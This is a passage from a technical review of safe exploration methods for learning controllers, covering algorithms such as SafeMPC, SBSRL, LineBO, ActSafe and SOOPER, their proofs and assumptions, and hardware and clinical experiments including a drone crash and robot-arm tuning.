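In their 2018 paper, Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum like the one in the Lyapunov experiments, with similar errors in the initial model. The GP started with 25 measurements from the terminal set. In the first test, the algorithm could start each of 300 trials from any state for which it had an acceptable return plan. With a plan length of T = 1, it could go only one step beyond the terminal set and soon had little left to learn. T = 4 gave the most information. With T = 5, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the terminal set. Longer plans became more useful as the model improved, so they suggest adjusting T during the run. In a second test of 200 steps without resets, adding a separate five-step plan for gathering information helped considerably, except with T = 1.

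The 2019 version added a task in which a cart moves along a rail while balancing a pole. The cart's goal was at 2.6 and the rail ended at 3, which left little room to overshoot. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes. The comparison method planned with the usual Gaussian approximation and had no return plan.

| Length of the task plan | Failed episodes without a return plan | Failed episodes with SafeMPC (T = 2) | Cost without a return plan | Cost with SafeMPC |
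|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are for the final episode and exclude failed runs. With a sufficiently long task plan, SafeMPC did almost as well as the other method's successful runs. Koller and colleagues attribute the other method's failures with short plans to its ignoring later danger. With long plans, the optimizer sometimes found no solution, and the method had no backup plan.

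The tests are better evidence for the return plan than for the theorem. Both papers fixed β at 2 and gave the algorithm information a real user would lack. In the 2018 test, the terminal set came from the pendulum's true region of attraction, and in the cart test, the backup policy came from the true equations of motion. Someone with a real machine would first have to certify a terminal set, for example with a Lyapunov function.

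### Guaranteeing exploration as well

SafeMPC's theorem covers only safety, so a controller that always kept the system inside the terminal set would satisfy it too. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) guarantees exploration as well as safety, but it assumes exactly known dynamics and uses the GP to model an unknown safety function of the state, which could describe unmapped obstacles. The controller can therefore predict the robot's path exactly, so uncertainty doesn't compound from step to step.

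The robot may measure at any certified state whose interval is at least ε wide, provided it can get there and back to a known safe set without leaving the certified region. As in SafeOpt's proof, the squared widths of the intervals at the measured states add up to at most Cβ²γ. Each is at least ε², so after n measurements

$$n\,\varepsilon^2 \le C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n$$

For common kernels on a bounded region, the right side grows more slowly than n, so exploration must end. When it does, the robot's estimate of the safety function is accurate to within ε everywhere the robot can safely reach and return from.

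SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials has an extra factor for the number of reachable settings, because its proof restarts its count whenever the safe set grows. The proof by Prajapat and colleagues doesn't need to restart, because a measurement at an uncertain state is informative however the safe set has changed. In the earlier example with eleven settings, removing this factor would make the bound about fourteen times smaller, and a finer grid would no longer raise it.

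Their rule also suits moving robots better than SafeMDP's, because the robot can choose any sufficiently uncertain state, including one nearby. The practical algorithm, SageMPC, explores only as far as its goal requires and replans as soon as it gets new information. It also uses a known slope limit to certify more states. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated it with a car model among unknown obstacles.

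### Where exploration has to stop

When the dynamics are unknown, the model and the region that the system can safely explore depend on each other. With a better model, more actions can be certified as safe, and trying those actions improves the model. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this process ends.

Their model gives a set of possible next states for every pair of a state and an action, without probabilities. A feasible zone is a collection of such pairs from which the system can always continue safely. Every state in it respects the limits, and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. The algorithm repeats two steps:

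1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Test every pair in that zone, then use a Lipschitz constant L to rule out next states for the pairs outside it.

For example, suppose the states are the whole numbers from 0 to 6, and the zone contains actions for states 0 to 3. One tested state-action pair leads to state 1. An untested pair at distance 1 from it has an allowed state and, according to the model, could lead anywhere. With L = 2, its next state must be within 2 of state 1, which leaves only states 0 to 3, so the pair can join the zone. With L = 3, state 4 is also possible, so the pair must stay out.

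Yang and colleagues prove that the sets of possible next states never grow and the zone never shrinks. On a finite grid, the process therefore ends after finitely many rounds, in what they call an equilibrium. The zone is then as large as the model allows, and more data from inside it would not improve the model. Some safe actions may still lie outside the zone because the data and the slope limit are not enough to rule out a dangerous outcome.

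Small differences in prior knowledge can determine how far the process gets. One simulated system, with a position and a speed on a grid, had a true Lipschitz constant of 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds | Share of the truly feasible zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An L only 16% too high stopped exploration almost completely. Making the initial model exact only for states within a distance of 1 from rest, instead of 2, had a similar effect. Only 0.44% of the zone was explored, even though L was correct.

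When L is unknown, Yang and colleagues advise starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until exploration works reasonably well, without going below the true value. But someone who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering it.

The second step is also hard to compute, because finding every next state that the slope limit rules out is NP-hard. The practical algorithm therefore uses a simpler test that may miss some of these states. On a simulated pendulum, the algorithm explored 52% of the truly feasible zone. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the rest was unreachable in principle or whether the simpler test had stopped the process early.

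### Testing a policy on sampled models

Checking every possible next state is impractical for most continuous systems, and ellipsoids can become too large to be useful. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) instead draws M complete functions from the GP, each a possible version of the dynamics. Its algorithm, SBSRL, simulates a policy under all of them and accepts it only if it stays within the safety limit every time. As data come in, SBSRL clips the sampled functions to the latest confidence intervals.

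The real dynamics don't have to be a random draw from the GP. The proof needs only one of the M functions to be within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere. With q state variables and a norm bound B for each, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-q(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

Here e^{−φ(ζ)} is the probability that a random function from the GP stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. The exponential inside the logarithm is a lower bound on the probability that any one sample is close enough. The formula ensures that the probability that none of the M samples is close enough is at most δ.

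The required number of samples grows extremely fast with B. For two state variables and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 250 samples with B = 2 and about 330 billion with B = 5, even if φ(ζ) is zero. If a random function had a 10% chance of staying within ±ζ, the number for B = 2 would rise to about 25,000.

A larger ζ reduces the number of samples but requires a bigger safety margin. The algorithm has to lower the permitted cost by

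$$\frac{\zeta\,\sqrt{q}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_n}$$

where T is now the length of an episode and C_max is the highest possible cost per step. With ζ = 0.01, two state variables, 50 steps, C_max = 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the margin is about 354, although an episode can't cost more than 50. In this case ζ would have to be far smaller, which again raises M.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their GP experiments and five models in a version with neural networks, which the theorems don't cover. With B = 2 and two state variables, the formula guarantees at most a 43% probability that any of the 30 samples is close to the real system. Vignola and colleagues describe the required number as a conservative worst case and observe that far fewer samples are enough in practice. Only experiments support this claim, but it is plausible, because a policy that works under 30 models may well work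 on the real system even if none of the models is close to it.

The theorem also uses a weaker definition of safety than SafeMPC does, limiting only the total cost of an episode averaged over random noise and starting states. A limit of 1 allows a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 200 and none in the others.

SBSRL also comes with an exploration guarantee. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are safe under all samples and expected to pass through enough uncertain states. The uncertainty requirement has no effect when the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. Exploration ends when no safe policy does. The guarantee is that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy is nearly as good as any that the algorithm could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies. It assumes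 that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model that the prior knowledge allows.

In simulations, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without breaking the cost limit in any of five runs per task. A version that checked only the GP's mean prediction broke the limit on both tasks. However, the main experiments drew a new error at every step, independently of the previous ones, instead of sampling complete functions. This is faster, but the theory does not cover it.

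Independent errors partly cancel, but a wrong model can err in the same direction at every step. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors add up, their total after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 if they are independent and 2.5 if the error is the same at every step. Vignola and colleagues therefore compared this shortcut with two methods that sample complete functions. All three earned similar rewards. The shortcut and the method analysed in the theorem had no violations, but the other method, which draws new functions after every episode, had a few small ones on the cart task.

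## Working in more than a few dimensions

Most of the experiments described so far involved two to four adjustable settings or state variables. A particle accelerator has hundreds of settings, and a walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds. Safe exploration becomes harder with more dimensions for four separate reasons, and a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

### Four costs that grow with dimension

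SafeOpt's grid is the most obvious obstacle, because the algorithm updates an interval for every candidate setting in every round. With 50 values per input, there are 2,500 settings for two inputs and 15.6 billion for six. At a million intervals per second, one round with six inputs would take more than four hours. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes SafeOpt as difficult to apply with more than three inputs for this reason.

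Adding inputs also increases the amount of data needed, because each measurement covers a smaller share of the space. With the drone's kernel, two settings that differ by one length scale in every input have a kernel value of 0.48 with one input, 0.14 with four and 0.03 with ten. The problem remains when a slope limit is used. If every input ranges from 0 to 1 and each trial certifies all settings within a distance of 0.1, covering the whole range takes at least 32 trials with two inputs and about 194,000 with six.

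GP regression also slows down as data accumulate. The time needed for a full fit grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and the time needed to add one measurement grows with the square. Kirschner and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand trials. More dimensions make this worse only indirectly, by requiring more data.

Finally, verifying a Lyapunov function on a grid requires a grid point within a distance τ of every state. With q state variables, the centre of a grid cell is √q times as far from its corners as in one dimension, so the spacing must shrink as q grows. If τ is 0.01 and each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the test needs (100√q)^q points.

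| Inputs or state variables | Grid with 50 values each | Minimum trials to cover the range | Points in the Lyapunov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 32 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 2,027 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 194,000 | 216 trillion |

### Searching one line at a time

Kirschner and colleagues' algorithm, LineBO, avoids covering the whole space by searching one line at a time. It draws a line through the best setting found so far, finds the best point on that line to within ε, and then draws a new line through that point. A grid along one line is small however many inputs there are. The version that uses SafeOpt to search each line is called SafeLineBO.

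The line can follow a random direction, change one input at a time, or follow an estimate of the direction of steepest improvement. Estimating that direction takes roughly one extra trial per input, and in a safe run each of those trials must also be certified safe.

Near an optimum, random lines work surprisingly well. Suppose the function is a smooth hill there, and κ is the ratio of its strongest to its weakest curvature. With d inputs, the expected shortfall after K lines is at most

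$$\kappa\,d\,\varepsilon + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa d}\Big)^{K} \times \text{initial shortfall}$$

For a perfectly round hill, κ is 1, and the second term falls to a tenth of the initial shortfall after 22 lines with ten inputs and 91 lines with 40. Because of the first term, errors on individual lines matter more as inputs are added.

Finding the global optimum is much harder than improving locally. Without a safety constraint, the proven bound on the shortfall from that optimum shrinks like K^(−2/(d_e−1)), up to the error ε. Here K is the number of lines searched, and d_e is the effective dimension, which excludes directions in which the function never changes. Halving this bound takes four times as many lines if d_e is 5, and about 740,000 times as many if d_e is 40. LineBO therefore makes local improvement practical in many dimensions, but not unrestricted global search.

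SafeLineBO keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee on each line. If all lines share one GP and a uniform confidence bound, a single failure probability δ covers the whole run. Kirschner and colleagues also allow a separate model for each line, which saves computing time, but the user then has to divide δ among the models.

Unlike SafeOpt, SafeLineBO does not guarantee full exploration. If the safe region is U-shaped, with the seed at the top of the left arm and the best setting at the top of the right, a straight line between them crosses unsafe settings. SafeOpt could explore down and around the bend, but SafeLineBO moves its starting point only when it finds a better setting, so it stays in the left arm if performance is worse lower down. If the safe region is convex, a straight safe path to the optimum always exists, but SafeLineBO still has to pick a suitable direction.

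In constrained tests with two, six and ten inputs, each repeated 100 times, the line methods came closer to the optimum than SafeOpt and an existing heuristic for higher dimensions. The results depended strongly on the starting point. Kirschner and colleagues also used LineBO on a particle accelerator with up to 40 parameters.

Later optimizers outperform LineBO where safety is not required. *BOIDS* (2024) describes LineBO's practical performance as uncompetitive with recent high-dimensional methods. It suggests that the random directions and the small choice of settings on each line may be the causes, and proposes learning the directions from the data instead. For a safe learner, short steps along a line through a certified setting are easier to justify than distant jumps, so LineBO may rank differently when safety is required.

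### Replacing the grid with particles or balls

The heuristic in those tests was a particle-swarm version of SafeOpt, which Duivenvoorden and co-workers proposed for controller tuning in 2017. The algorithm scores a group of candidate points instead of every setting on a grid. Each point moves towards the best positions that it and the rest of the group have found, with a penalty for leaving the safe set. This search happens in the computer, and only the final choice runs on the machine.

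If the algorithm checks that choice against the GP's lower bound, a poor search doesn't make the trial less safe. But a poor search can miss an important expander, so SafeOpt's proof that the run eventually explores everything within reach no longer applies. In Kirschner and colleagues' tests on problems with six and ten inputs, SafeLineBO found better settings than the swarm method.

LoS-GP-UCB, which Fiedler and colleagues designed for moderately high-dimensional problems, represents the safe set without a grid. It certifies settings in the same way as LoSBO, so each reading y_i at a setting x_i certifies a ball around that setting with radius

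$$r_i = \frac{y_i - E - h}{L}$$

The safe set is the union of these balls. After 100 trials, the algorithm stores at most 100 balls besides the seed, regardless of the number of inputs. An ordinary optimizer can search each ball for the highest upper confidence bound, and the algorithm then tries the best point found.

This keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee, but the balls still cover very little of a high-dimensional space. Like Safe-UCB, the algorithm can also get stuck, because it always tries the setting with the highest upper bound.

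The slope limit becomes more restrictive with more inputs. If the function can change at a rate of 1 in each of 40 inputs, moving all of them by 0.01 can lower the score by 0.4, as much as moving a single input by 0.4.

### Assuming that the function has a simpler structure

Methods that need less data usually have to assume something about the function. Kirschner and colleagues name two common assumptions: that the function is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few inputs, or that it varies only within a low-dimensional subspace.

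For a sum of one-input functions, the matching kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} k_i(x_i,x_i')$$

With six inputs and 50 possible values for each, the learner then has to estimate 300 numbers instead of 15.6 billion, because it can add the separate effects of each input to predict their combined effect. Suppose a controller scores 5 at the seed, 4 after a change in the first gain, and 3.5 after a change in the second. Under this kernel, both changes together must give 4 + 3.5 − 5 = 2.5. If the three measurements were free of noise, the GP would have no uncertainty about this untried setting.

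That certainty is dangerous if the gains interact. If making both changes lowers the score by another 4, the true value is −1.5, yet a threshold of 0 would not prevent the trial. The confidence bounds are still valid for additive functions, so they ensure safety only if the gains don't interact. Adding kernel terms that each depend on two inputs would let the model represent this interaction, but it would need more data.

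One way to use a low-dimensional subspace in a safe method is to search only settings of the form x₀ + Az, where x₀ is the seed, A is a fixed matrix and z has two or three components. Each z then corresponds to exactly one setting of the machine. Restricting a function to the subspace never increases its RKHS norm under the restricted kernel, so the original bound B remains valid and SafeOpt's guarantee holds within the subspace, although the best setting may lie outside it.

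The engineer could instead let the machine's settings vary in all directions but give the model only z. This assumes that the omitted directions don't affect safety. If they do, two settings with the same z can have different safety values, and the engineer may wrongly certify one as safe based on a measurement at the other.

Learning A from earlier machines fits the first approach well, because A is fixed before the run. Learning it from the current run's readings changes the kernel mid-run, which creates the same difficulty as refitting the length scale. REMBO, an optimizer without a safety guarantee, avoids learning A by choosing a random subspace, but the user has to specify its dimension. LineBO benefits from unimportant inputs without the user having to specify how many there are. Kirschner and colleagues tested this without safety constraints by adding irrelevant inputs to standard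 problems, up to a total of 20, and LineBO remained competitive with most other methods.

### Speeding up GP regression without losing the bound

A controller that plans with a GP may have to evaluate it thousands of times per second, so a GP with a large data set can be too slow. Many approximations make GPs faster. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) present one with confidence bounds that hold everywhere at once. They say no earlier approximation came with such bounds.

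The method represents the unknown function as a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves. It takes their frequencies from a regular grid and keeps those to which the kernel gives the most weight. Regression then only has to estimate the M coefficients of these waves. With N measurements, computation time grows with M³ instead of N³ for a fit, M² instead of N² for an update, and M instead of N for a prediction. By these formulas, with 10,000 measurements and 500 waves, a prediction would be roughly 20 times faster, an update 400 times and a fit 8,000 times.

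Leaving out waves introduces an error, which the bound has to include. If Pg is the part of the function g that the retained waves can represent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every input z and every number of measurements,

$$|g(z)-\mu(z)| \le |g(z)-Pg(z)| + \beta\,\sigma(z)$$

The multiplier β has the same form as the computable one described earlier, plus a term for the effect of the omitted waves on the data. Jagdt and colleagues bound the first error by 2B times the square root of the total weight of the omitted frequencies. A user can therefore choose an acceptable error and keep enough waves to meet it. The norm bound B is still needed, and it now also determines how many waves to keep.

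Jagdt and colleagues tested the method in SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and one action. They used the proven multiplier instead of β = 2. Over 50 runs, SafeMPC gathered about as much information with the fast GP as with a full GP. The full GP slowed down as the initial data set grew, while the fast GP's computing time per planning step hardly changed, so with large data sets the fast GP was faster. Its runtimes varied more from run to run, because different kernel settings required different numbers of waves.

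The test was also favourable in other ways. The planner's model used a mass of 0.149 kg, close to the true 0.15 kg, and the team estimated B from noise-free samples of the model error, which are not available for a real machine. They also fitted the kernel to the initial data, although the theorem assumes a kernel chosen independently of the noise.

There is another assumption in the use of waves, which repeat after a fixed period. Jagdt and colleagues made the period 1.2 times the width of the domain and argue that the effect on non-periodic functions is negligible if the period is long enough. Their formula for this error contains the factor

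$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\text{period}-\text{width})^2}{2\,\text{length scale}^2}\right)$$

The factor is 0.0003 if the length scale is a twentieth of the domain's width, but 0.61 if it is a fifth. A period of 1.2 times the width may therefore be too short for slowly varying functions.

The method makes large data sets practical, but high dimensions remain difficult because the number of waves grows quickly with the number of inputs. Keeping all frequencies within ten grid steps of zero gives roughly 300 waves for two inputs, 4,200 for three and 5 million for six.

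### Verifying a Lyapunov function

A neural network can represent a Lyapunov function of many state variables, but someone still has to check that the function decreases everywhere in the level set. At a million points per second, the grid test in the table would take 0.02 seconds with two state variables, 27 minutes with four and almost seven years with six. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) therefore name the state grid as a limitation of Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 algorithm.

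A checker can save a lot of work by using large cells where the function decreases by a wide margin. In the earlier example with v(x) = |x|, the margin at x = 1 was 0.2 and the combined slope limit was 2.6. A grid point there can cover states up to 0.077 away, compared with the 0.01 used for the whole grid. In six dimensions, a region with the same margin and slope limit would need about 200,000 times fewer points. The cells must still be small near the resting point and at the edge of the certified region, because the margin is small there.

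Recent demonstrations have mostly avoided this computation by using small systems or skipping a full check. In 2026, Tonini and colleagues and Harting and colleagues both used systems with two state variables. Pauli and Barreau relied on a numerical search, which can more easily miss a small bad region in higher dimensions.

### Replacing the GP with neural networks

A policy for a complex robot can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, far too many for SafeOpt. Other methods learn a model of the system's dynamics, use it to predict what a policy would do, and accept the policy only if its predicted cost is low enough. Because these methods don't search a safe set of parameters directly, the policy can be as large as necessary, but the model has to predict every relevant part of the system's state.

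*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-stage algorithm. It first chooses policies that visit uncertain states, as long as each policy's expected cost stays within a budget under every plausible model. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing the reward under the same safety condition.

With GP models, the theorem guarantees that the policy meets the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. As with SBSRL, the budget limits only the average cost. The bound on the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The neural-network experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps.

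For large problems, As and colleagues replace the GP with several neural networks trained on the same task and use the differences between the networks' predictions as the measure of uncertainty. The policy has 750,000 parameters and works from camera images. The algorithm adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted cost, and the user tunes that multiple by experiment.

The networks also need data before their predictions are useful. In the main image-based experiments, the learner first collected 200,000 steps (200 full episodes) without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, which As and colleagues compare to an initial phase under supervision. The low violation counts afterwards therefore don't describe safe learning from the first trial.

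Wendl and colleagues replace this phase with a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or existing data, which their algorithm, SOOPER, uses as a backup. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the backup takes over after that action. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and future costs are not discounted. SOOPER allows an action with an estimated future cost of 12, but if the estimate is 17, the backup policy acts instead.

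SOOPER improves its main policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the backup policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from then on. The main policy therefore learns to avoid these takeovers only where it can do better than the backup.

| Test | What the policy observes | Violations after any warm-up |
|---|---|---|
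| ActSafe with GPs, pendulum and cart-pole | Physical state | None |
| ActSafe with networks, three navigation tasks with rare rewards | Images | One |
| ActSafe with networks, humanoid walking between poles | Images | Far fewer than with an unsafe explorer |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks including a walking humanoid | State or sensor readings | None in average cost |
| SOOPER, cart-pole | Three images of 64 × 64 pixels | None in average cost |
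| SOOPER, real remote-controlled race car | State, partly from motion capture | None in average cost over five repetitions |

These systems are much more complex than a drone with two gains. On the race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup policy's reward. But the humanoid in the ActSafe test already had a reliable walking controller, so the algorithm only had to learn where to walk. In the simulated SOOPER tests, each cost was usually an average over 128 runs, which can hide runs that exceeded the budget.

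### What the proof assumes about the model

Both theorems require a well-calibrated model. A GP meets this requirement if its kernel, norm bound and noise limit are correct. No comparable result exists for an ensemble of neural networks, so its calibration has to be assumed.

Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose five networks predict that a robot's next position will be 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and the true value is 0. The standard deviation of the predictions is about 0.06, so β would have to exceed 30 for an interval of β standard deviations on either side of the mean to include the true value.

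SOOPER's theorem also assumes that the backup policy is safe under every model the prior knowledge allows. From every state, its expected cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A backup that brakes well on a dry track but skids on a wet one could fail this condition when the robot needs it.

The proven safety penalty is also very large. SOOPER's cost estimate adds λ times the model's uncertainty at every step, where

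$$\lambda = C\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt q)\,\beta}{\sigma_n}$$

Here η is the discount factor, q is the number of state variables, σ_n is the noise level of the dynamics, and C is at least the highest cost per step. With C = 1, η = 0.99, q = 4, β = 2 and σ_n = 0.1, λ is 5,940. A constant uncertainty of 0.001 would add 594 to the estimated total, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. With that penalty, the backup policy would act almost all the time. Wendl and colleagues found that their learner stayed within the budget over a range of penalties, which supports the method but doesn't follow from the theorem.

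Users can recalibrate a neural network by widening its prediction intervals until they contain, say, 99% of a set of test measurements. But a safe learner collects those measurements in states it already considers safe. The intervals may be much less reliable in the states that a new policy would visit next, and the decision to allow that policy depends on the intervals in those states.

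## What hardware and clinical experiments have shown

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulation, where researchers can check afterwards which settings were unsafe. On a real machine nobody knows the true function, so an experiment shows only which settings the algorithm tried and what the sensors recorded.

### How many machines have used safe methods

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune a controller directly on hardware. They list 16 of these, about 15%, under safe exploration. Another 57 used the basic method with no extension. Three of the 16 appeared in 2025, the same number as in each of 2021 and 2023, so there is no sign of rapid growth.

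Six of the 16 experiments used laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors, pendulums and miniature race cars. Five used industrial or large scientific equipment, including two precision motion systems, an electric motor and a free-electron laser. The other five tuned a soft gripper, a hockey-playing robot, an autonomous racing car and two robots with legs.

The count is only approximate. Two of the 16 are the drone papers by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which both describe the same 30-flight experiment. The list also omits GoSafeOpt's test on a robot arm and a 2024 study by Menn and co-workers that the review itself discusses. Menn and co-workers tuned a car's steering controller with a method that, like LoSBO, relies on a slope limit. According to Stenger and colleagues, such tuning reduces the time and expertise needed to adapt a controller to a new vehicle.

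The vast majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, but Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune up to 40 on the free-electron laser.

Most practical applications set β to 2 or 3, and a Matérn kernel with short length scales is the most common choice. These settings do not always prevent violations. Wischnewski and co-workers used β = 2 and such a kernel on their racing car in 2019, and they blamed the resulting violations on wrong GP settings. Stenger and colleagues therefore say an important next step is to demonstrate, outside the laboratory, how to determine β and the GP's settings before a run.

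### Two drone controllers, one crash

In the first drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues made 30 flights, none of which fell below the performance threshold. The two published accounts disagree about the GP's settings, so it is hard to tell how conservative the model was. Both give the prior standard deviation as 5% and the noise as 10% of the starting controller's performance, but the 2016 paper measures that performance by the controller's full cost, and the later paper by its margin over the threshold, which is 20 times smaller.

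With the larger values and β = 2, the starting controller would have needed about 20 flights before its lower bound reached the threshold, but the real run moved away from the starting gains after about three. With the smaller values, the model assigned a low probability from the start to any controller missing the threshold by more than a tenth of the starting margin, even though the search range included gains that were certain to crash the drone.

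In the longer study, Berkenkamp and colleagues also tuned a nonlinear controller with two parameters, a time constant that sets how quickly the drone corrects an error and a damping ratio that limits overshoot. The seed was a time constant of 0.9 and a damping ratio of 0.8. The task was again a one-metre move, but the score now measured only how far the drone was from its target.

When the only safety requirement was a minimum score, the algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Controllers with such low time constants react aggressively and amplify measurement noise. The drone crashed seriously, and the team ended the experiment.

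The same kind of requirement had worked for the first controller because its score also penalized tilt, rotation and control effort, so aggressive gains scored badly before they became dangerous. In the second case, the score could stay high until the drone crashed and then drop abruptly, which breaks the smoothness assumption. A larger β would have slowed the run without fixing the model, because a function with a jump has no finite norm under the kernel used.

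The team then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity. The move is difficult to perform below 0.4, so even good controllers had little margin. This time the algorithm stopped expanding before it broke the limit, and it found a better controller, with more damping and a slightly shorter time constant.

Next, the drone flew a circle of one-metre radius at 1 m/s. It had to keep its root-mean-square tracking error below 0.2 m and respect the same limit on angular velocity. The algorithm still tried only settings that met both limits. The team then treated speed as a context and always chose the highest speed for which the model had a certified setting. This raised the speed to 1.8 m/s, where the best settings only just met the error limit.

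The clean flights show that the method can work on a real drone when the measured quantities give warning of danger. The crash happened on the same drone with the same algorithm, after the engineers had chosen a plausible but inadequate definition of safety.

### A robot arm next to a wall

The GoSafeOpt experiments used a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to follow a known path without coming too close to a wall. The algorithm tuned three numbers, each scaling the arm's stiffness in one direction. A value of 1.0 is the manufacturer's setting, and the highest value allowed was 1.2. The search started from a seed of 0.6 in each direction.

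GoSafeOpt and a particle-swarm version of SafeOpt each made three runs of 50 trials, and neither broke the safety limit. GoSafeOpt found considerably better settings. In at least one trial outside the certified set, the arm moved towards the wall and GoSafeOpt switched to a backup policy in time.

The best stiffness was 1.2 in two of the three directions, and the arm tracked its path better than it did with the manufacturer's settings. Since 1.2 was the upper end of the range, higher values may work better. The developers could not show that this task has separate safe regions, so the test does not prove that GoSafeOpt reached one that SafeOpt could not.

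The run also departed from the theory. The team fixed the multiplier at 3, and the rule for switching to a backup used the kernel's correlation between states instead of the limits L_s and Ξ. The team took a range for the GP's settings from a simulator, then adjusted those settings in cautious experiments on the real arm. This is sensible engineering, but the reported runs are weaker evidence about a first run on an unfamiliar machine because they started with settings that had already worked on that arm.

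### Tuning below a micrometre

Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, tuned four gains of an industrial positioning stage that moves along a straight axis and can return to a position to within 0.7 micrometres. They limited the average position error, and they also limited the strongest vibration in the velocity error between 140 and 1,250 hertz so that the algorithm could not improve accuracy by making the stage shake.

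One experiment compared SafeOpt on a grid with a version that searches continuously, GoOSE, and the manufacturer's automatic tuner. All the learning methods used β = 3 and a squared exponential kernel with fixed length scales. Each final controller was then tested at ten positions.

| Method | Average error compared with the automatic tuner | Time for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid, stopped after 50 trials | 160% higher | 253 minutes |
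| Automatic tuner | – | 2 minutes |
| GoOSE, 100 trials | 40% lower | 18 minutes |
| Continuous SafeOpt, 100 trials | 56% lower | 37 minutes |

Zagorowska and colleagues describe continuous SafeOpt as 30% better than GoOSE, but the errors they measured were about 26% lower. Continuous SafeOpt's advantage over the automatic tuner is large enough to matter in a factory, with the stage reaching its target in about 120 milliseconds instead of 160. However, the tests at ten positions covered only the final controllers, so repeated tuning runs might rank GoOSE and continuous SafeOpt differently.

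By the fiftieth trial, one round of grid-based SafeOpt took 20 minutes, mainly because the algorithm had to test every safe grid point as a possible expander.

The account of the hardware experiment omits the seed and the number of trials that broke a limit. The experiment is good evidence that the method improves performance, but it cannot support a claim about safety.

### The results side by side

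| Experiment | Parameters | Trials | Seed | β and length scales | Violations | Result | Bounds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, linear controller | 2 | 30 | Stable but poor gains | 2; 0.05 | None | Faster, smoother move | Heuristic |
| Drone, nonlinear controller, minimum score only | 2 | Not reported | Time constant 0.9, damping 0.8 | 2; 0.05 | Serious crash | Experiment ended | Heuristic |
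| Same, with a limit on angular velocity | 2 | Not reported | Same | 2; 0.05 for the score, 0.2 for the limit | None | Better tracking within the limit | Heuristic |
| Robot arm, GoSafeOpt | 3 | 150 in three runs | 60% of factory stiffness | 3; 0.1 | None | Better tracking than with factory settings | Heuristic |
| Positioning stage, continuous SafeOpt | 4 | 100 | Not reported | 3; 50, 100, 200 and 0.3 | Not reported | Error 56% below the automatic tuner's | Heuristic |

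None of these experiments used the proven multiplier, so none of them tests the theorem's guarantee.

The length scales chosen for the first drone controller, the robot arm and the positioning stage are each between about 7% and 15% of the search range. An engineer could use these percentages as a first guess for a similar machine, but they don't justify the choice, because the width of the search range doesn't indicate how fast the machine's response changes.

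The review gives fewer details about other machines. Widmer and co-workers combined safe exploration with changing contexts on a legged robot, again with fixed GP settings. Yang and co-workers tuned a two-legged robot, which Stenger and colleagues cite as an example of using simulation to find a robust starting point. But a starting point found in simulation can be unsafe on the real machine, so engineers still have to test it there.

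### Patients

Medicine was one of the original motivations for safe exploration, but few of the hardware experiments have been medical. Stenger and colleagues list 17 medical studies, mostly on exoskeletons, prostheses and assistive robots. They list none of these under safe exploration, and 11 used basic Bayesian optimization, including one that tuned electrical stimulation of the nervous system to produce chosen movements.

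The main clinical result comes from Sui and colleagues, who used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy. In such a setting, the seed consists of treatments that doctors have already studied well.

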